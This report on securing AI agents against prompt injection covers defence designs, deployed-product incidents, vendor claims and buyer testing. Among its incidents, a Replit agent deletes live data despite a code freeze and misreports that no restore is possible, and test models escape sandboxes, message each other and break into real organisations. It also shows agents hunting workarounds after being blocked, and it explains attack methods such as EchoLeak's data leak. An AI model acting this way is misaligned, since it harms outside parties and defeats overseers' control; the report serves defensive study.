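| FIDES with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Both agents with checks stopped every attack, but FIDES completed more tasks, by about 8 points on average and by 16 points with OpenAI's o1, a stronger model. When Costa and colleagues switched the checks off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because its planner can choose to read the contents of a variable.

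The perfect security score is a best case, because the researchers labelled as untrusted exactly the data fields that AgentDojo's attacks use. The shop would have to label its data without knowing which fields an attacker will write to.

FIDES lost between 16 and 46 points compared with an unprotected agent, while CaMeL lost 7, but the tests used different models and conditions, so these figures are not a fair comparison of the two designs. Some of the losses are deliberate, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent.

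### What the rules let through

None of these designs can check whether a sentence is true, so the refund agent can still misstate the returns policy if the model makes a mistake. CaMeL does not cover attacks that only change text, and Fokou does not cover harmful content or attempts to persuade the user. Costa and colleagues point out that a planted instruction could make their isolated model return an empty summary, which the agent would then send on as if nothing were wrong.

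An agent can also misuse actions that the rules permit. In one AgentDojo task, the agent had to change a user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so the model judged by the amounts alone, decided that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password. The change broke no rule because the amounts were trusted data. Narisetty and colleagues consider attacks that use only permitted actions an open threat and have not yet tested one.

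Rules also depend on whoever wrote them. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) observes that the guarantees of CaMeL and FIDES hold relative to an existing policy, and asks where that policy comes from. If a language model writes it, as in Progent, an attacker can try to mislead that model. People also forget things when they write policies. Hong and colleagues found that the airline test suite let agents cancel flights that had already flown, because its designers had put the rule against this in the prompt and not in the cancellation tool. People can forget labels too, and Narisetty and colleagues warn that FIDES in its deployed form treats data as trusted when its label has been forgotten.

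Finally, the enforcement software may have bugs. Narisetty and colleagues cite a 1972 standard that requires such software to check every request, resist tampering and be small enough to verify. A 20-line refund check is easy to verify, but an interpreter that runs programs and tracks the origin of every value is much harder.

### People who approve without reading

Many of these designs send a request to a person when the rules don't settle a case. Code can guarantee that the software sends the request, but not that the person reads it. Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention after many such requests.

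Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a prompt to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

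The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a shop manager would. Anthropic also used the results to argue for its classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. But the fall from 17% to 5% was among similar testers doing similar work, so it is good evidence that people pay less attention when they see more prompts. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

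The number and type of questions therefore matter. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests. A manager who sees five large refunds a day, each with its delivery record, is likely to pay more attention than one who has to approve every email the agent sends. Fokou's system limits how often it can ask and treats five minutes of silence as a refusal, so an attacker can't wear the user down with a flood of requests.

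### Usefulness and cost

The main argument for these designs is that an attacker gains nothing by persuading the model to break a rule that the software enforces. The attacker must instead find a harmful action that the rules permit, a flaw in the policy, or a bug in the software, and developers can look for all of these before release.

The main objection is that a restricted agent is less useful. A paper by researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, accepts this limitation in exchange for security. Its designs constrain agents "to explicitly prevent them from solving arbitrary tasks".

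How much this matters depends on the agent. A refund agent has a few tools and a short list of permitted actions, so the shop can write most of its rules as simple checks, and the results of Hong and colleagues suggest that these need not reduce the number of tasks it completes. A general assistant that reads email, browses the web and runs programs needs something like CaMeL, and its task completion falls more. The smaller drops for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 indicate that better models reduce this loss. Willison also notes that the reader can be a smaller model than the planner, which saves money, and could run on the user's own computer, which would keep private emails away from the planner's provider.

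Better models help less with the work of maintaining the policy, which the CaMeL paper lists among the system's limitations. When a shop starts selling gift cards, for example, someone has to decide whether a refund may go to a gift card, who may approve it and which new data to trust. Until they do, the software will either block honest customers or allow payments nobody has considered.

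## What has gone wrong in deployed products and test environments

Unlike experiments, incidents show how safeguards work under conditions nobody chose. Accounts of them usually come from the person affected, the researcher who found the failure or the company responsible. Each has a stake in how the incident is described, so it matters who established the facts.

### Prompts: Replit and Grok

Replit sells an AI agent that writes programs from customers' descriptions. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an application and had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing. The AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page reports that the agent ran destructive commands anyway and that the application lost its live data.

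No software enforced the freeze, which existed only as text in the agent's context window. The agent had permission to delete the production database, which holds the data that real users depend on. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore an earlier copy. According to Fortune (2025), he recovered the data by hand. SaaStr points out that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it could not have known whether a restore was possible.

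Tom's Hardware quotes the agent's explanation that it "panicked instead of thinking". A model asked to explain itself will write something plausible, so the quote is weak evidence of why the agent issued the command. The rest of the account is better supported, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed that an agent working in development had deleted production data.

Masad's main remedy was to enforce the rule outside the conversation. Replit began separating development databases from production ones automatically, which he said would prevent such deletions "categorically". Replit's documentation now explains that the editor keeps using the development database after a customer publishes an application, so later changes do not directly modify live data. A customer could presumably still damage that data by publishing faulty code. An assume-compromise test with a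 single delete command from the development side would have exposed the original problem before it affected any customer.

The failures of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's AI company xAI runs on the social network X, came from the people and software that write its prompt. In May 2025 it began answering unrelated posts with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, bypassing its review process. The company promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from editing them without review, and have staff monitor its replies around the clock.

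Two months later Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed an update to the code that supplies its instructions. For about 16 hours, old instructions were active again, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. xAI said the underlying model had not changed. A review of prompt edits might miss this kind of fault, because the instructions reached the model through a code change.

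If xAI's account is right, both episodes were unintended experiments similar to Anthropic's tests with and without a safety prompt, except that the prompt changes made the model's behavior worse instead of better. They are also evidence of a weakness in Grok's training, which should have kept the model from praising Hitler whatever tone it was told to match. The posts were public, but the explanation of their causes depends on xAI's word because only xAI could see who changed what.

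### Classifiers: EchoLeak and the Fable 5 dispute

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and documents. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security described a flaw in it called EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee one email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot might fetch that email along with confidential files, follow the instructions, and put confidential text into a web address. The employee's browser would then contact that address, sending the text to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything.

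Microsoft had a classifier to catch planted instructions, but the email got past it because it was worded like a message to a person. Two other controls were meant to keep the data in. One removed links to outside addresses from Copilot's answers, and the other limited which sites the browser could contact, but Aim found a gap in each. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers, and said it had affected no customers, though only Microsoft could check whether anyone had used it.

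The two controls enforced in code failed because their rules had exceptions, which a programmer can find and close, unlike a classifier's misses. The labels in Microsoft's FIDES design would also have addressed the leak if the software had treated a link in an answer as a way for data to leave.

The argument over Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was largely about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic had tested the model extensively to make sure it was not easy to jailbreak. Shortly after the release, a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" it. He said he had used several AI agents to draw out useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and he posted screenshots. He also posted what he said was the system prompt, but that leak would matter little, since Anthropic publishes the one for claude.ai.

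Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak, which in its view has to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which Anthropic called a longstanding limitation of nearly all language models. The company added that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs, and that the rest contained only general, already public information. Its review of recent usage found no sign that anyone had got dangerous content past the safeguards.

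Coaxing a model past its refusals is a jailbreak under the usual definition, and Anthropic's reply more or less concedes that this happened. But Anthropic denies that the classifiers failed. Both sides could be right, because the model's refusals and the classifiers are separate layers.

Anthropic's narrower definition makes sense for weapons, where the harm depends on how much real help the attacker gets. It is less useful to a buyer with other risks. A customer arguing for a $400 refund will not trigger classifiers for cybersecurity or biology, so the shop depends on the layer that Anthropic says people can get past by persuasion.

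The evidence on both sides is limited. Pliny chose his own screenshots. Anthropic searched its own logs and could find only what its tools detect. Independent experts could settle much of the disagreement by comparing the disputed answers with those of an unguarded model, as Anthropic's researchers did when grading attacks in their bounty programme.

### Several layers: the agent attacks of July 2026

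Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents within about ten days in July, each in a different way. One team poisoned an agent's memory. Text planted there can keep influencing the agent in later tasks, after the original email or web page is gone.

Another team, from the company Manifold Security, attacked Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in a user's browser. The extension offers nine built-in tasks that start when the user clicks. It did not check that a click came from a person, so any other extension in the same browser could fake one and have Claude read the user's email, documents and calendar.

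Even a perfectly behaved model could have carried out the request, because it appeared to come from the model's own user. The fault was in the ordinary code meant to establish who was asking. A second control, the user's approval, limited the damage for people who had left it on. Manifold rated the flaw high in severity by default and critical for users who had switched on "Act without asking", a mode in which the reading happens silently. These were demonstrations by researchers, with no known victims. Manifold sells security for AI agents, so it benefits from the alarm, but it is easy to check whether a fake click works.

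### Isolation: tests with a way out

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can hack, and they usually turn off the product's safeguards to see what the model itself can do. Isolation then has to provide the protection that all the other layers normally would. In 2026, four developers disclosed that models under test had reached real systems outside the test environment.

| Developer | Why there was a way out | What the models reached | How the developer found out |
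|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Unknown flaws in a service that the sandbox could use | Hugging Face, an application on another cloud platform, and OpenAI's own research systems | Its own security alert |
| Anthropic | Internet access left on by mistake | Outside organisations, in four incidents | A search of its old test records |
| Meta | Internet access left on by mistake | One unnamed company | Its testing contractor told it |
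| Google | Internet access left on by mistake | Three companies | Its testing contractor told it |

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its sandboxes had no internet access but could use a shared service for installing software, which could itself reach the internet. Agents found flaws in the service, used it to get online, and left messages there for one another. Many were stuck on very hard hacking exercises and went looking for the answers. In July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and took some private data and credentials. The sandbox rule covered the agents' own connections but not those of a service they could direct.

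OpenAI had warnings from late May, when one internal team noticed forbidden internet access. On July 4 the agents' activity took down the shared service, and the security team rebuilt it without realising that agents had been using it to communicate. The tests resumed, and by July 8 the agents were online again. They reached Hugging Face's systems within days. An OpenAI alert exposed the activity on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.

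The tests also ran without the system prompt, classifiers and automatic review that protect OpenAI's products. OpenAI later measured how often its models try to compromise infrastructure during these exercises, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's system prompt and surrounding software switched on. Because the two were switched on together, the result does not show how much each contributed. OpenAI also says that the monitors it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident.

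Training worked in some agents but not in others. Several read the messages, recognised the activity as hacking and refused to join. One hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent wrote that it could. Another agent's message has no authority under OpenAI's ranking of instructions, and training on that ranking is meant to prevent this failure. OpenAI found that an earlier training run had rewarded similar cheating. It investigated with the security company CrowdStrike. METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI safety organisations, published their own report on the models' behaviour.

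OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The exercises came from Irregular, a company that builds hacking tests for AI developers. Claude was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The prompt therefore gave the models a reason to treat real targets as simulated. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about which systems were in scope would probably have prevented this.

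The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and carried on, assuming that the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the package site's security removed it about an hour later. An internal research model stopped when it realised its target was real. When Anthropic reran that model from earlier points in the record, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by chance.

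In July Anthropic called these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. It later withdrew that judgement, saying it had relied too much on Claude's stated beliefs. Mythos 5 had repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, yet it kept attacking when researchers edited the record to make a simulation seem less likely, and stopped only when the evidence against a simulation was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness, though it maintains that the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

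Anthropic also found that Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three incidents and that auto mode would have blocked two. A monitor that reads Claude's reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the mistaken claim in that reasoning that nothing was real. A safeguard that relies on the model's own account of events can therefore repeat the model's mistakes. METR has agreed to investigate these incidents independently.

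Meta's and Google's cases also came from tests by Irregular. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Meta confirming that its model had behaved much like other companies' models and promising a full retrospective. *How Meta's AI breached a real-world corporate network* (Financial Express) adds that Meta's Muse Spark reportedly changed the internal systems of the company it broke into. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May using guessed passwords and publicly exposed login details, and stopped once it recognised that the systems were real. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on how the tests should run.

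OpenAI describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on, to give agents the conditions a real attacker would have. These tests came with no promise of isolation, so the models' judgement and the testers' monitoring had to keep the agents within bounds.

All these models had been told to hack something, so Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. A case in Australia weakens that argument, at least for another company's models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that Transluce, an independent research lab, traced OpenAI agents that were doing ordinary data retrieval. When three websites returned errors, the agents began probing them for weaknesses. At an Australian health statistics agency, a firewall blocked the agents, and they instead fetched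 the file from a server meant for testing the site.

Transluce says that the file was public and that it saw no evidence of successful exploitation. Australia's government has given a more serious account of what may be the same episode. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access in June to files on a portal for Medicare statistics, and that OpenAI did not tell the government until September 10. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that its models accessed patient records, but acknowledged that they had taken unintended actions.

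Training still matters where enforcement is weak. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic tested Mythos models in over 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Mythos 5.2's output also shows more suspicion of being tested, so the improvement in real use may be smaller.

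### What incidents cannot show

An incident shows that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens. The closest figure to a rate comes from Anthropic's first search, which found six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But that total counts every run in which Claude could have obtained internet access. A buyer would want the share among runs in which the connection was actually open and the model had a reason to use it. That share must be higher if some connections were closed.

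The first search also missed a batch of runs with internet access, which included a fourth incident, from January 2026. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious. Few companies keep or search such records, so a developer that reports four incidents may have a better safety record than one that reports none.

Many failures probably never become public. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them. Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google first chose not to publish its incidents, on the grounds that they had caused no damage, and confirmed them only after questions from The Wall Street Journal. Irregular responded to its incidents in *Addressing Recent Incidents* but did not give the total number, according to The Record's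 *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. Transluce, which worked from the public records of a website-scanning service, warns that the agents may have succeeded through private scans it could not see.

Nobody can rank the layers by counting their failures either, because a layer that protects millions of products will appear in more reports than one that protects a few hundred, even if it fails less often in each. Successes are reported even less often than failures. Outsiders know that a firewall stopped OpenAI's agents in Australia only because the agents had sent their requests through a service that published them. If the shop's payment software refuses an improper $400 refund, the refusal will be recorded only in a log.

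## How a buyer can check a vendor's safety claim

Suppose a vendor offers the online shop a ready-made refund agent and describes it as "secure against prompt injection". Many failures never become public, so a clean record is weak evidence for that claim. The shop has to judge the claim from documents and its own tests.

The documents usually come from two companies, the vendor that built the agent and the developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, that made the model inside it. A vendor's sales material often quotes figures from the developer's tests of the model, which don't include the vendor's prompts, tools or permissions.

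### What four large developers publish about prompt injection

In spring 2026, VentureBeat reviewed the safety documents of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that no two were directly comparable. Anthropic reported attack success rates for four settings (tool use, coding, screen control and browsing). OpenAI gave one robustness score for known attacks on connectors, which link a model to services such as email. Google claimed that Gemini 3 was more resistant to attacks but gave no number, and Meta reported on its LlamaFirewall filter but not on a model.

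More figures are now available, but their test conditions still differ. In the table, the Claude and GPT rows come from system cards published in September 2026, the Gemini row from Google DeepMind's agent-swarm study, and the Meta row from Meta's own test.

| Product | Setting and attacker | Attempts | Safeguards | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Coding, tools and screen control; saved attacks | 15 | Weapons and hacking classifiers on, injection safeguards off | 1.0% |
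| Claude Opus 5 | Coding; attacker that practised on the test scenarios | 200 | Injection probes on | 40 of 40 scenarios |
| GPT-6 Astra | Coding, tools and screen control; saved attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Tools; adaptive attacker | Up to 320 | Off | 34 of 100 scenarios |
| LlamaFirewall | Tools; fixed attacks | Fixed list | On | 1.75% |

Only the Fable 5.1 and Astra results are close to comparable. Both come from Gray Swan's benchmark and use 1,804 and 1,810 attacks drawn from contests in the same two quarters. Anthropic also reports 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best result there for another company's model, and 24% to 53% for most of the rest. Fable 5.1's lead looks real because it ran without Anthropic's injection safeguards, while OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on.

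Fable 5.1's 1.0% is an average over different settings. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 4.1% of the time when the agent controlled a screen, 0.3% when it wrote code, and 0.0% when it used tools. The tool-use figure is the closest to the shop's situation, but it covers saved attacks hidden in content the agent reads, not a customer who argues with the agent directly.

Some developers measure only one of these two threats. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic dropped its measure of direct prompt injection early in 2026, arguing that planted instructions matter more to businesses. That is reasonable for an email assistant that only its owner talks to, but a refund chatbot takes messages from strangers, so its buyer also needs a measure of direct injection.

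OpenAI reports scores for both direct and indirect prompt injection, and a vendor will be tempted to quote the better one. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that Sol scored 99.99% on direct attacks and 97.13% on indirect ones. GPT-6 Astra scored the same on direct attacks but 99.79% on indirect ones. Sol therefore failed about 14 times as often as Astra when the attack came through outside content, a difference that doesn't appear in the direct scores. A vendor that says only that its agent "runs on GPT-6" hasn't told the buyer which of the two models it uses.

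### Figures that change after publication

When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, it reported that attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. By September, the figure was 4.8%. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the new runs included requests that a classifier passed to another model. A vendor that still quotes 2.0% would be reporting the July test accurately, but the figure is out of date as a measure of risk.

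Headlines go out of date in the same way. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* was a fair response to a test of 129 browser scenarios in which no attack worked. Six weeks later, Anthropic published results for a stronger attacker in coding environments. It succeeded against Opus 5 in 90.93% of attempts without injection probes and 18.21% with them, and it succeeded at least once in every one of the 40 scenarios either way. Both results remain valid because they concern different settings and attackers.

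Other changes correct mistakes. Gray Swan discovered that it had mislabelled some earlier runs of Claude 5 models as "without thinking". Those runs had used extended reasoning, because the service switched it on by default. OpenAI amended the GPT-6 Astra card on three dates in its first month, once to replace health scores that came from a misconfigured test. It has also dropped its connectors test, saying that recent models score too close to perfect. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.963, down from 0.998 for its predecessor, and a buyer can no longer see whether later models score lower still. A dated copy of any document the shop relies on is worth saving.

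These documents are mostly the developers' own work. Anthropic ran most of the Fable 5.1 evaluations itself. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used the earlier Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it, a risk Anthropic acknowledged. Outside testers sometimes find much higher failure rates because they test differently. Promptfoo, a company that tests AI products, found that jailbreaks against GPT-5.2 succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% of the time over several messages. OpenAI's card for that model had no equivalent figure.

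One table in the Astra card deserves more attention from a shop than the injection scores. It shows how many harmful outcomes occurred when OpenAI put its models into simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions.

| Unauthorised transactions | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Without a confirmation policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| With a confirmation policy in the instructions | 7.4% | 4.3% |

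The confirmation policy is text that tells the model when to stop and ask the user. It helped the older model a lot and the newer one modestly, but it did not reduce Astra's rate of leaking data, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. OpenAI designed these tasks to be tricky, so results on ordinary work should be better. But even with the policy, about one task in 23 ended in an unauthorised transaction. An agent that makes such transactions needs a limit in the payment software even if no attacker ever sends it a message.

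### Less information from the companies that build agents

Companies that build agents on other developers' models tend to publish less. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey by researchers at Cambridge, MIT and other universities, examined 30 widely used agents. The researchers found no published results from the company's own safety tests for 25 of them, and none from outside testers for 23. Thirteen of the agents could work with very little supervision, and the companies behind only four of those had published safety evaluations of the agent itself, as distinct from the model inside it.

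A company may have run tests without publishing documents about them. Some companies share results only with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, so the shop should ask. The index also predates the 2026 system cards. Still, a small vendor's website probably won't give an attack success rate, and VentureBeat advises treating the setting as untested in that case.

### What auditors look at

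The vendor may offer certificates instead. The most common document is a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses a company's internal controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Security is always covered, and the other four topics, including confidentiality and privacy, are optional. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and includes the auditor's samples.

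A Type 2 report gives the shop good evidence about whether the vendor's staff follow its controls. The auditor may have checked that staff had approval to change the production system, which is relevant to the kind of failure xAI described when someone altered Grok's prompt without review. The auditor does not normally test the model by attacking it. The vendor also chooses which products the report covers, so the shop should confirm that the refund agent is included. The shop should also carefully read the list of exceptions, where a control failed in the auditor's sample, and the list of controls that the vendor's customers have to operate.

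ISO 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. A certification body checks that the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks and effects of its AI systems, and set up a process for correcting problems. The standard sets no maximum attack success rate. Anthropic has held this certificate since January 2025. About a year later, it found in its own tests that an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded against Opus 4.6 in more than half of the screen-control scenarios with safeguards on. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because a company can manage a risk carefully and still have a lot of it. ISO 27001 works similarly for information security in general.

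AIUC-1 comes closer to answering the shop's question. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, introduced it in 2025 specifically for agents. Certification requires outside testers to attack the product at least every quarter, including by trying to make it call tools it should not. The company earns money from certification, which is a reason for caution, though an insurer that certifies weak products will also pay for their failures. Passing doesn't give the shop the number it needs, so the vendor should also hand over the test report, including the number of attacks, whether the attacker adapted, and the model version.

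### What the law makes developers disclose

Current laws on developers of the most powerful models focus on disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It mainly addresses catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. An agent that gives away $400 refunds falls far below that threshold.

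New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 with similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. These laws apply to developers with very large models and revenues, so they almost certainly won't cover the refund agent's vendor. Developers send the incident reports to the state, and these provisions don't require them to warn each business that uses their models.

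The EU's AI Act is more useful to a buyer. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on those models documentation of their capabilities and limitations, though some open-source models are exempt. A vendor selling in Europe should have this documentation, so the shop can ask to see any part that covers the vendor's kind of use. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine their developers. Anthropic publishes one compliance framework for both the California law and the EU's code of practice, so its customers can at least read how it intends to comply.

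None of these laws makes anyone publish an attack success rate for prompt injection.

### False claims about accuracy

Ordinary consumer-protection law applies to smaller companies. In September 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. The attorney general's office concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals.

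A buyer could also have used simple arithmetic to question Pieces's advertised rate of less than one severe error per 100,000 summaries. When a test finds no errors, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives the approximate upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence. Supporting Pieces's rate would therefore take about 300,000 summaries without a severe error. If a clinician needed five minutes to check each summary, the work would take 25,000 hours. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but it agreed to explain how it defines and calculates any such figure it advertises and to tell customers about known harmful uses of its products.

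The US Federal Trade Commission has brought comparable cases. In December 2024 it alleged that IntelliVision lacked adequate evidence for its claim that its facial-recognition software could not be fooled by a photo or video. The settlement bars the company from making such claims without competent testing. A claim that a product is "secure against prompt injection" is very similar, because it also promises that the product will withstand people who are trying to make it fail.

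In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission acted against Workado, which advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent tests found it was 53% accurate on general text. The detector was trained mainly on academic writing, and it performed poorly on other kinds of text. Similarly, a model may resist attacks in a browser but fail to resist them as a coding agent.

These cases ended in settlements, so no court ruled on the evidence, and none concerned prompt injection. They still suggest that a regulator will look for the evidence a company held when it made the claim. A settlement can also help buyers directly. After the Commission accused Evolv, a maker of AI weapons scanners, of exaggerating what its scanners could detect, some schools gained the right to cancel their contracts. The shop should keep the vendor's claims in writing, including those in a salesperson's emails.

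### Rewriting the claim

Developers' staff also make loose claims. Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". That fairly summarized several tests in July, but in the September tests the older Sonnet 5 resisted attacks better in two of the settings. Without safeguards, browser attacks succeeded in 0.28% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 2.09% against Opus 5, and the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19.47% of attempts against Sonnet 5 with reasoning on.

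Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". If the vendor's phrase means that nobody can redirect its model, the vendor is claiming more than OpenAI, which probably made the model. The vendor may mean something narrower and true, and a buyer can find out by filling in six details.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues for describing a realistic attacker before building a system, and the same order works for buying one. At the shop, the attacker may be a customer with several accounts, or a stranger whose text arrives in a document that a customer forwards. With that settled, the shop can ask the vendor to restate the claim. A good answer about refunds would look like this:

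1. The property is that the agent never pays more than $100 on an order without a manager's approval.
2. The source is a check in the payment software.
3. The threat model is an attacker who controls every word the model writes but has no access to the manager's login or the payment server.
4. The number of attempts is unlimited.
5. The model version does not matter.
6. The evidence is the text of the rule, the results of an assume-compromise test, and a list of every account that can move the shop's money.

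The shop also wants the agent not to reveal one customer's address to another. If the vendor relies on the system prompt for this, the evidence has to be a rate that specifies the number of attempts and the model version, such as two disclosures in 3,000 attempts by an adaptive attacker against a named model with the vendor's own prompt. The phrase "secure against prompt injection" covered both properties, but the vendor can guarantee only the first.

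For the second property, the vendor may answer that it has never measured the rate. That answer is more useful than a 99% figure borrowed from elsewhere, because the shop then knows to ask for a stronger control, such as software that lets the agent look up only the logged-in customer's orders.

### Questions that fit the source

If the vendor relies on the model's training, the shop should ask which model the agent uses and which of the developer's tested settings the agent falls under. It should also ask which model responds when a classifier intervenes, because with a fallback like Fable 5.2's, a model other than the one named on the invoice may process some emails.

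For a rule in the system prompt, the useful evidence is test results with and without the rule, from the model version now in use. The buyer should also ask what customers would learn from reading the prompt, since one of them will eventually see it.

A classifier can affect the shop's finances as well as its security, because each false alarm delays an honest customer's refund. The vendor should be able to say how many of the shop's emails the classifier would stop and what happens to them next. If the vendor quotes a developer's result with safeguards on, the shop needs written confirmation that the vendor's product runs those safeguards, since a model bought through an API may come without them.

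When a vendor says its code enforces a safety rule, a buyer can ask whose permissions the code checks and whether any action can bypass the check. TechRepublic advises having application code check every tool call against the logged-in user's permissions, and requiring human approval for payments. Cloud Security Alliance's *Designing Prompt Injection-Resilient LLMs* (2026) recommends treating a model's output like any other untrusted input, and giving each agent its own login that can call only the tools it needs. A vendor whose agents all share one administrator account has a weak answer to these questions, however good its model is.

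The table applies this to claims that vendors commonly make.

| Claim | What it can mean | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| "Secure against prompt injection" | Few attacks worked in some test, or software limits what a hijacked agent can do | Success rates by setting and number of attempts; assume-compromise results |
| "99.99% robust" | Direct attacks rarely worked in the developer's own test | The rate for planted instructions, the number of trials and the kind of attacker |
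| "Built on the safest model" | The developer's model did well in one setting | Exact model and version, fallback models, and which safeguards the vendor gets |
| "Guardrails block unsafe actions" | A classifier, a list of phrases or a fixed rule | Miss and false-alarm rates, or the text of the rule |
| "A person approves every payment" | The software waits for approval, or the prompt asks the model to wait | The check in code, and how often reviewers refuse |
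| "SOC 2 and ISO 42001 certified" | Auditors reviewed controls or management | The scope, the full SOC 2 report and its exceptions |

### The shop's own test

The shop should get the vendor's written permission and a test copy of the agent that moves no real money. The assume-compromise test is the cheapest, so it comes first. The programmer should try a $400 refund with no approval, one for $100.01, one that reuses an approval from another order, one to a different card, and several $90 refunds sent at the same moment. The programmer should also try every other tool that issues something of monetary value, such as store credit, gift cards or discount codes, because the vendor may have limited only refunds.

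The agent may look for such routes on its own. OpenAI tested what its models do after meeting a barrier such as an "access denied" message. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find another way to finish the task in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra did in 19%. OpenAI says the stakes in these tests were mostly low and that it switched off the product's outer controls. Still, an agent whose refund is blocked could similarly issue a gift card of the same value, and only a limit on the gift-card tool would stop it.

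Next, the shop can test the model's behaviour, which takes many trials. It might write 30 situations and try each ten times, changing the wording in response to what the agent does. Some emails should invent an approval, some should argue over several messages, and some should carry instructions in an attachment. An equal number of honest but awkward emails will show whether the agent gets its good score by refusing people. If no attack works, up to about 10% of similar situations might still be breakable, a cautious bound based on the 30 situations rather than the 300 emails.

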